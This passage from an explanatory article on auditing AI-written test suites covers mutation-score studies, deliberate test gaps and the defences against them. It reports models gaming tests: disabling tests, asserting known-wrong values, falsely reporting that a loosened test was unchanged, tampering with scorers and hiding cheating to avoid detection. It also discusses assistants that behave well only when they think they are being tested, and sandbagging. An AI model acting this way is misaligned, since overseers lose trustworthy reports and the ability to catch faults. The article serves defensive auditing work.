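Each setting produced one suite from the buggy version of each method and another from the fixed version, for a total of 8,268 suites with 101,123 tests. The prompt contained the method and parts of the surrounding code. A suite counts as detecting the bug if at least one of its tests passes on the fixed version and fails on the buggy one.

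The main results use suites written from the fixed code, so they show whether a suite would catch the bug if someone introduced it later. For each suite, the researchers used PIT to compute raw and normalised mutation scores for the method under test. They then correlated these scores with the share of real bugs detected, at three levels.

| Level | What the researchers compared | Raw score | Normalised score |
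|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Random sets of 100 methods, with suites from all the models | 0.475 | 0.511 |
| Within one model | Random sets of 100 methods, with suites from one model | Weak | Weak |
| Across models | One average per setting (13 points) | 0.863 | 0.493 |

The figures average the scores over methods. When the researchers instead pooled all the mutants, which gave more weight to methods with many mutants, the raw score's correlation across models fell to 0.622.

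Across models, the raw mutation score tracks real-bug detection strongly. A second measure, based only on rankings, implies that in about seven out of eight pairs of settings, the one with the higher score also caught more real bugs. But the correlation of 0.863 is based on only 13 points, so its approximate 95% interval is wide, from 0.60 to 0.96. Even that interval treats the points as independent, although four of them come from just two models.

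The normalised score did worse, and its correlation across models was not statistically significant. The normalised score ignores code that the tests never reach, and how much code a model's tests reach may account for much of the difference between good and bad models. This is another reason to report the raw score.

### Suite size and coverage in the replication

Suite size mattered much less in this study than in the earlier ones. The number of tests correlated only weakly with both mutation score and bug detection. When the researchers cut every suite to the same number of tests, the raw mutation score still correlated with bug detection across models.

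| Correlation with real-bug detection, across models | All tests | 3 tests | 5 tests | 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mutation score | 0.863 | 0.702 | 0.695 | 0.833 |
| Branch coverage | 0.861 | 0.679 | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| Statement coverage | 0.617 | 0.205 (not significant) | 0.528 (not significant) | 0.589 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how the suites were created. Earlier researchers drew a set number of tests from a whole project's pool, so a larger suite checked more of the program. A model that writes tests for one method tends to write more when the method needs more, so size by itself adds less.

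Branch coverage ranked the models about as well as the mutation score did, and it takes far less computation. It might be enough for someone who only wants to choose a model, but it wouldn't be safe in an audit of a suspicious suite. Suites A and B for `may_refund` have identical branch coverage, and an author who wanted to pass a coverage check could easily write suite A. The suites from the 13 settings were not written with that aim.

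### Why the link is weak within one model

Each model's average covers roughly the same methods, so luck and differences in bug difficulty largely even out. An individual suite is tested against only one bug. Catching it may depend on one input, but the suite's mutation score depends on dozens of mutants that have little to do with that bug.

Even a weak correlation can reflect a meaningful difference in bug detection. Suppose a model's suites catch half of the bugs overall, and half of the suites have high mutation scores and half low. With a correlation of 0.2, the high-scoring suites would catch 60% of their bugs and the low-scoring ones 40%. An auditor who trusted every high-scoring suite would still be wrong 40% of the time.

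The statistical ceiling that Chen and colleagues describe also applies here. Averaging over random sets of 100 methods doesn't remove it, because the averages have the same correlation as the individual suites under random sampling. So the link may be somewhat stronger than "weak" suggests.

A more important limit for auditors is that each setting produced only one suite for each version of a method. The experiment therefore shows that a model's high-scoring suites for some methods are not much better at catching bugs than its low-scoring suites for others, which may be because some methods have easier mutants or harder bugs. An auditor building a baseline from new suites compares suites that one model wrote for the same code, and the experiment didn't test that comparison. The link between mutation score and bug detection could be stronger there, since both suites are run against the same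 mutants and bugs. The closest evidence is the results for suites of fixed size in Papadakis and colleagues. These are not encouraging, although those suites were random selections of tests and the ceiling lowered the correlations.

### When the code is already faulty

All of these correlations assume that the model wrote its tests from correct code. Zhao and colleagues give an example of what happens otherwise with `StringUtils.equals`, a Java method that should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents, even if their types differ. For example, it should treat "abc" stored as a `String` as equal to "abc" stored as a `StringBuilder`.

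The faulty version compares the two texts with Java's built-in `String` method, which returns true only if the other text is also a `String`. It therefore treats the `String` "abc" and the `StringBuilder` "abc" as different. The fixed version uses the built-in method only when both texts are `String` objects and otherwise compares their characters.

The same model wrote a test for this case from each version of the code. The test written from the fixed code asserts that the two texts are equal, while the one written from the faulty code is a fault-enforcing test, because it asserts that they are not.

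If the faulty version were the reference, the validity filter would remove the correct test and keep the wrong one, as it did when the refund limit was mistyped as 501. The wrong test could even raise the mutation score, because it kills a mutant that returns true where the faulty code returns false.

The audit works much better with the fixed version as the reference, because that version contains a check for two `String` objects that the faulty version lacks. A mutation operator that replaces a condition with a constant can make this check always true. The mutant then behaves exactly like the real bug, and the correct test kills it.

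Mutation analysis therefore doesn't apply when the aim is to find bugs already in the code. Coverage isn't a good substitute, because its correlation with bug detection was weak at all three levels for suites written from the buggy versions.

### What an auditor can conclude

A mutation score is a reasonable guide for choosing between models, as long as the code they work from is correct. It is a much weaker guide to which of one model's suites will miss a real bug. The first conclusion is some reason to think the differences between models in TestSuiteBench are real, though the task in that benchmark is quite different.

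The replication covers only Java, well-known public projects and one prompt, and its models are all from 2025 or earlier. The models may have seen the developers' tests in training, but they weren't just repeating what they remembered, because the tests they wrote changed with the version of the code in the prompt. The result across models is based on only 13 data points and could easily change with another prompt or newer models, especially if those models are closer in ability. The weak link within a single model is probably more robust, despite the doubts about how to measure it, because it held for all the models and fits the earlier results for Java and C.

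A defender of mutation testing could reply that surviving mutants are useful to an auditor even if the score doesn't predict the detection of real bugs. Each surviving mutant that isn't equivalent to the original code is a specific change in behaviour that the tests don't detect. If `<=` can become `<` in `may_refund` without a test failing, no test checks a refund of exactly 500.

The evidence supports this reply. Most of the bugs that Just and colleagues studied had at least one mutant that only the bug-exposing test killed, and Chen and colleagues caught more bugs by first choosing tests for the easy coverage and then choosing tests to kill the surviving mutants. This justifies using mutants to find gaps, but not using the score to certify that none remain. A suite could kill every mutant and still miss a bug like the 63 for which Just and colleagues could find no suitable mutation operator.

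The auditor should therefore read the surviving mutants, starting with those in code where a mistake would do the most harm, and treat the percentage as secondary. Past bugs give a better estimate of how well the suite catches real bugs. If the project has a record of them, the auditor can put each one back into a separate copy of the current code and count how many the suite catches, using the same rule as Zhao and colleagues. The author of the suite must not have seen the tests that developers added with the fixes. This method measures the detection of real bugs directly, but the estimate will be rough. For example, catching 24 of 40 past bugs gives a 95% interval of about 45% to 75%.

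## A test author who leaves one gap on purpose

A project's old bugs and a random sample of mutants are useful because nobody chose them with the current tests in mind. A test author who leaves a gap on purpose knows which case is missing and can put a fault there, or tell someone who will. The auditor has to work out whether any injected fault fell in the gap and, if one did, whether the surviving mutant looks different from one that survived because of an ordinary oversight.

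### The eighth mutant

Suite B kills all seven standard mutants of `may_refund` but misses the one, described earlier, that exempts managers from the suspension check. One more test kills this eighth mutant:

```python
def test_suspended_manager():
    assert may_refund(100, "manager", True) == False
```

The five operators that produced the first seven mutants can't produce the eighth, because none of them adds a condition. Their closest mutant is mutant 7, which drops the suspension check for everybody. Any test that catches the eighth mutant also catches mutant 7, but a suite that tests suspension only with a clerk catches mutant 7 and misses the eighth.

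A deliberate gap is compatible with the coupling effect, under which a suite that kills every simple mutant catches most complex faults but not all of them. That is good enough when faults arise by accident. If the suite misses 1% of complex faults, an accidental one has a 1% chance of getting through. But somebody who can read the tests can choose the fault. They need only one that the suite misses, and among 500 candidates they can expect to find about five.

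The competent programmer hypothesis doesn't help either, because it describes people who are trying to write correct code. The eighth mutant is very close to the correct program, but the second condition in the argument by Budd and colleagues fails. That condition requires the test inputs to distinguish the program from every nearby program that behaves differently, and the test author, who chooses those inputs, left out suspended managers. An auditor who runs only the standard mutants won't notice the omission.

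### The chance of hitting the gap

Let g be the share of all possible faults that fall in the gap. If the auditor draws n mutants at random from those faults, the chance that at least one lands in the gap is:

1 − (1 − g)ⁿ

If a gap covers 0.1% of the faults, a random sample of 200 mutants has an 18% chance of including at least one that falls in the gap. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 mutants.

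Moving some of the mutants into the code where a mistake would do serious harm takes much less work than adding more mutants. Suppose that code holds 1% of the possible faults, and the gap covers a tenth of those faults. A mutant placed at random in that code then has a 10% chance of landing in the gap, and with 20 such mutants, the chance that at least one lands there is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰).

| How the auditor divides 200 mutants | Chance of a hit if the gap is in the high-harm code | Chance of a hit if the gap is elsewhere |
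|---|---|---|
| All at random | 18% | 18% |
| 20 in high-harm code, 180 in the rest | 88% | 17% |
| 50 in high-harm code, 150 in the rest | 99% | 14% |

The last column shows that the auditor loses very little by guessing wrong about where the gap is. The estimate of the suite's general strength is also only slightly less precise. With 180 random mutants instead of 200, the worst-case margin of error grows from 6.9 to 7.3 percentage points. The auditor should score the 20 aimed mutants separately, since they were not chosen at random.

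In a real audit, nobody knows g in advance. The formula also assumes that the source of mutants can produce a fault in the gap. The five standard operators cannot produce the eighth mutant, however many mutants the auditor makes. The aimed mutants should therefore come from a person or a model that has read the requirements.

### Recognising a hit

A mutant that lands in the gap survives, but so do many others. At a score of 55.5%, the best in TestSuiteBench, 89 of 200 mutants survive. Reading them all at five minutes each would take more than seven hours. If the mutant in the gap is among them, an auditor who reads 20 at random has a 22% chance of seeing it. A random sample of 200 mutants has only an 18% chance of including that mutant, so the overall chance is about 4%.

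Aiming mutants at the high-harm code makes the gap easier to find too. Of the 20 mutants there, about two should fall in the gap, and about eight of the other 18 should survive for ordinary reasons. Reading those ten takes less than an hour. It also helps to audit the suite again with new faults after the author has repaired the ordinary misses. At a score of 95%, only ten of 200 mutants survive, and a missing suspension check is easier to spot among ten than among 89.

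An auditor who reads the mutant that exposes a gap may still learn little about whether the gap was deliberate, because honest authors leave similar ones. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that agents test what a function should do but rarely what it should not do or what should stay unchanged. In one task, a mutant replaced the body of an email-handling function with a line that returns zero. GPT-5.4's test for already-seen messages asserted that the result was zero, that a certain call never happened and that two messages remained. All three assertions also hold for a function that only returns zero.

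Tests of access rules are especially prone to such omissions. One example in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) illustrates how tests can check that requested records come back without checking that restricted ones stay hidden. The missing test for a suspended manager is the same kind of omission.

A missed fault is stronger evidence of intent when the author rarely misses the same fault by accident. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 suite in 100 has a deliberate gap at a given spot. If the author's other suites miss that spot half the time, finding it unchecked raises the probability of a deliberate gap from 1% to only 2%. If those suites miss it once in 20 times, the probability rises to 17%. An innocent explanation is still much more likely, but 17% is enough to justify a closer look at the author's other work.

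Somebody has to write the missing test whether or not the author left the gap on purpose. The author's intent matters mainly for deciding how much else to recheck.

### What models have done to tests

Several sources from 2025 and 2026 describe models that weakened or bypassed tests. In most of these cases, the model seems to have been trying to get a passing result rather than planning to let a fault through. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which OpenAI's o3 "solved" a hard coding task by disabling the tests. *Building to the Test* (2026) found that coding agents with access to the tests put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo and left the requested library unused or missing.

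The records that Pasternak and colleagues read contain clearer examples from test authors. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol noticed while writing tests for a geometry library that the library returns 2πr² for the area of a circle instead of πr². Its final suite still asserts that a circle of radius 2 has an area of 8π, twice the correct value.

In another run, the model wrote a test to check that a river-depth function raises a particular error when inputs are missing. The source code contains a check meant to raise this error, but the function failed with an unrelated subtraction error instead. The model then changed the test to expect the subtraction error.

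The instructions explain much of this. Pasternak and colleagues told the agent not to change the source code and to stop once the whole suite passed. A correct test of the circle's area would have failed, so the agent could not keep it and finish as instructed. It could still have reported the bug separately.

The researchers also tried prompting the agent to list all the source files first, derive expected results independently of the program's output, and check coverage at the end. On 41 projects, the mutation score rose from 70.0% to 73.6%. The gain is small and comes from comparing one run with an average of three, but it suggests that clearer instructions prevent some of the omissions.

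A false report about a test can do as much harm as a weak test. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulated case at an education company. A test file required two different answers to the same input, so it always failed. An earlier change in the session had loosened the check to accept either answer, although only the company's curriculum board was allowed to edit that file. The model under test then took over and had to tell the release owner whether the tests passed. It noticed the loosened check but reported that the tests were unchanged. The model may not have changed them during its own turn, but the release owner was going to rely on its report when she opened the material to 40,000 students.

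The closest case to planning concerns a model's own score. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists two cases in which the model tampered with a scoring system so that it always returned a perfect score. In a third case, the model had a near-perfect submission that was obviously the result of cheating. It submitted a less suspicious one instead, and its reasoning mentioned avoiding detection. The model was hiding how it had earned a score, but it wasn't leaving a gap in the tests for a later fault to get through.

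Developers separate these questions to some extent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists its investigations of reward hacking (pursuing a score by unintended means) and sabotage capability separately. Capability also differs from inclination. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could evade monitoring of its reasoning, but notes that the evidence comes largely from evaluations that instructed it to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the strongest test author in TestSuiteBench, reports no new concerning alignment properties, though this is a general judgment and not a finding about test suites.

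Knowing omissions are therefore on record, but there seems to be no documented case of a model leaving a gap to let a particular fault through. This is only modest evidence that models don't do it. Pasternak and colleagues report no plan to do this in 675 runs. If such a plan would always have appeared in the model's recorded reasoning, and if the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound would be about 0.4% of runs. Neither assumption is safe. The researchers were looking for other failures, each project accounts for three runs, and the task gave the model no reason to plan such a gap. A successful deliberate gap would also look like an oversight to anyone who saw only the tests.

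### An author who expects to be tested

Kovařík and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical model of an AI system that does plan. In their example, a coding assistant writes either secure or vulnerable code each time a company uses it. The company first runs it on 1,000 tests, and deploys it for 10,000 uses only if it writes no vulnerable code in any test. The company thinks it 50% likely that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it prefers to write vulnerable code in real use.

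The result depends on what a misaligned assistant can do:

| Misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes all the tests | Expected vulnerabilities if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Writes vulnerable code at a fixed rate of 1% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Chooses its rate, but cannot tell tests from real use | 37% | 10 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 10,000 |

Most audits rely on the reasoning in the first row, where passing the tests looks like very strong evidence because it lowers the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000.

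In the second row, the assistant picks the rate p that gives it the most vulnerabilities on average. It passes the tests with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ and, if it passes, leaves 10,000p vulnerabilities. The product is largest at p = 1/1,001, which gives the 37% and the ten vulnerabilities in the table. Passing the tests then lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% only to about 27%. Testing still catches a misaligned assistant 63% of the time and makes any that pass behave well in nearly every use.

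These numbers depend heavily on how much the assistant values secure work relative to vulnerable work. The second row assumes that secure work is worth nothing to it. By the researchers' formula, if secure work is worth even a thousandth as much to the assistant as vulnerable work, its best rate of misbehavior drops to zero.

In the third row, testing provides no information about what the assistant will do in real use. This can happen even if the assistant can't always tell tests from real use. If real use often contains a clear sign that it is real, such as something no tester could have set up, the assistant can behave well until it sees such a sign, and extra tests will never catch it. If tests often contain signs that they are tests but real use rarely contains signs that it is real, the assistant has to misbehave when it sees no sign either way, so a test without a sign can still catch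 it.

Models sometimes suspect that they are being tested. Kovařík and colleagues reprint a record in which Claude 3.7 had reason to believe that a high biology score would prevent its deployment. It planned to give some wrong answers, then wondered whether the test was really measuring its honesty, and submitted correct answers.

The researchers also add a third option, "pretend", in which the assistant does whatever best serves its aims among the actions the company can't tell apart from good behaviour. With this option available, a misaligned assistant never simply complies. Leaving a gap in a test suite is close to pretending. In the model, vulnerable code in a test is proof that the assistant is misaligned, but a missing case isn't, because honest test authors miss cases all the time.

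Kovařík and colleagues present these models as basic illustrations, not descriptions of real systems, and leave out factors such as the cost of testing. They warn against concluding from the second row that enough tests can make the harm as small as anyone likes, because that fails once the assistant can pretend or can recognise real use. A modest practical lesson for auditors is that audits should cover suites from ordinary work, picked at random and without notice, so that the author has no special occasion to be careful.

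### Defences, with their costs and limits

The simplest defence is to draw new faults after freezing the suite and keep them secret, so that the author can't have written tests to fit them. A mutant or planted bug that the author has already seen no longer serves this purpose. The default mutants from a tool such as mutmut or PIT are suspect too, since anyone with the code can generate them. Every audit therefore needs a new set of faults and a new check for equivalent mutants. Secrecy also doesn't make a random sample more likely to reach a small gap.

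Choosing faults by harm addresses that weakness. The mutants aimed at one concern, described earlier, are a way to do this when the auditor can name the feared outcome. For a short function with a few rules, the auditor can be more systematic and list every combination of conditions:

| Employee | Amount | Refund allowed? | Checked by suite B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk in good standing | up to 500 | yes | call 1 |
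| Clerk in good standing | over 500 | no | call 2 |
| Manager in good standing | up to 500 | yes | not checked |
| Manager in good standing | over 500 | yes | call 3 |
| Suspended clerk | up to 500 | no | call 4 |
| Suspended clerk | over 500 | no | not checked |
| Suspended manager | up to 500 | no | not checked |
| Suspended manager | over 500 | no | not checked |

The auditor makes eight mutants, one per row, except that the eighth combines the last two rows. Each mutant gives the wrong answer only for its own row or rows. Suite B kills four of the eight. Three of the survivors pay money to a suspended employee, and the fourth refuses a manager a small refund, which is only an inconvenience.

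The table doubles with every additional yes-or-no rule, so ten rules would need 1,024 rows. That limits the method to small pieces of critical code. The method also finds only harms that depend on the listed conditions. If a fault affects suspended managers at only one of the shop's branches, a table without a column for the branch won't show it. Someone who knows the business has to choose the columns, and their time is the main resource the method requires.

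A second test suite, written by an unrelated author, gives the auditor a check that the first author doesn't control. The auditor runs both suites on the same mutants and reads the ones that only the second suite kills. In TestSuiteBench, Egashira and colleagues found that suites from Sol and Gemini killed only 550 of the 5,546 mutants that Opus's suites missed, or about 10%.

But those are mostly mutants that Opus failed to catch while presumably trying. A deliberate gap is a behaviour the author could have tested but didn't, so the mutants Opus did kill are a better comparison. Of those 6,584 mutants, 3,080 were killed by both Sol and Gemini, so either model alone would have caught at least 47%. If a deliberate gap is as easy to test as what Opus normally tests, a second suite has roughly an even chance of covering it. Nobody has tried this with real deliberate gaps, and an author who picked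 an obscure case would lower the odds.

A suite from Sol or Gemini cost an average of less than two dollars per application. The 550 extra kills come to about three per application, which an auditor could read in a quarter of an hour. Comparing kills can reveal the gap only if a mutant reaches it, but the auditor can avoid this limitation by keeping the second suite and running both from then on. The second suite's tests then protect the program even if no one has found the gap. Keeping both suites makes the test run longer and adds tests to maintain.

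To judge whether a gap is intentional, it helps most to compare the suite with the author's record on the same kind of fault. As the example with 2% and 17% shows, a miss is stronger evidence of intent when the author almost always catches that fault. The record can be the baseline of new suites described earlier or saved results from past audits. It has to cover one kind of fault, because a gap of 0.1% barely changes an overall score. A gap that the author leaves habitually will look normal against either record. Saved results also lose value whenever the developer releases a new version of the model, because they may not apply to it.

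The last defence is to have someone other than the test author write tests for the critical requirements. This doesn't depend on a mutant hitting the gap or on anyone guessing what the author intended. `may_refund` must not let a suspended employee refund anything, so the independent tests would check a suspended clerk and a suspended manager. An auditor can check each test by changing the code to violate the requirement and confirming that the test fails.

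The test author shouldn't be able to edit these tests, and someone should review any change to them. At the education company, a rule about who could edit the file did not prevent the edit, so a technical lock is safer than an instruction. Each requirement takes expert time, which makes this defence practical for dozens of rules but not for thousands. A requirement that nobody thought critical also gets no independent test. For the few rules whose failure would do serious damage, writing these tests is probably the best use of an auditor's first hour.
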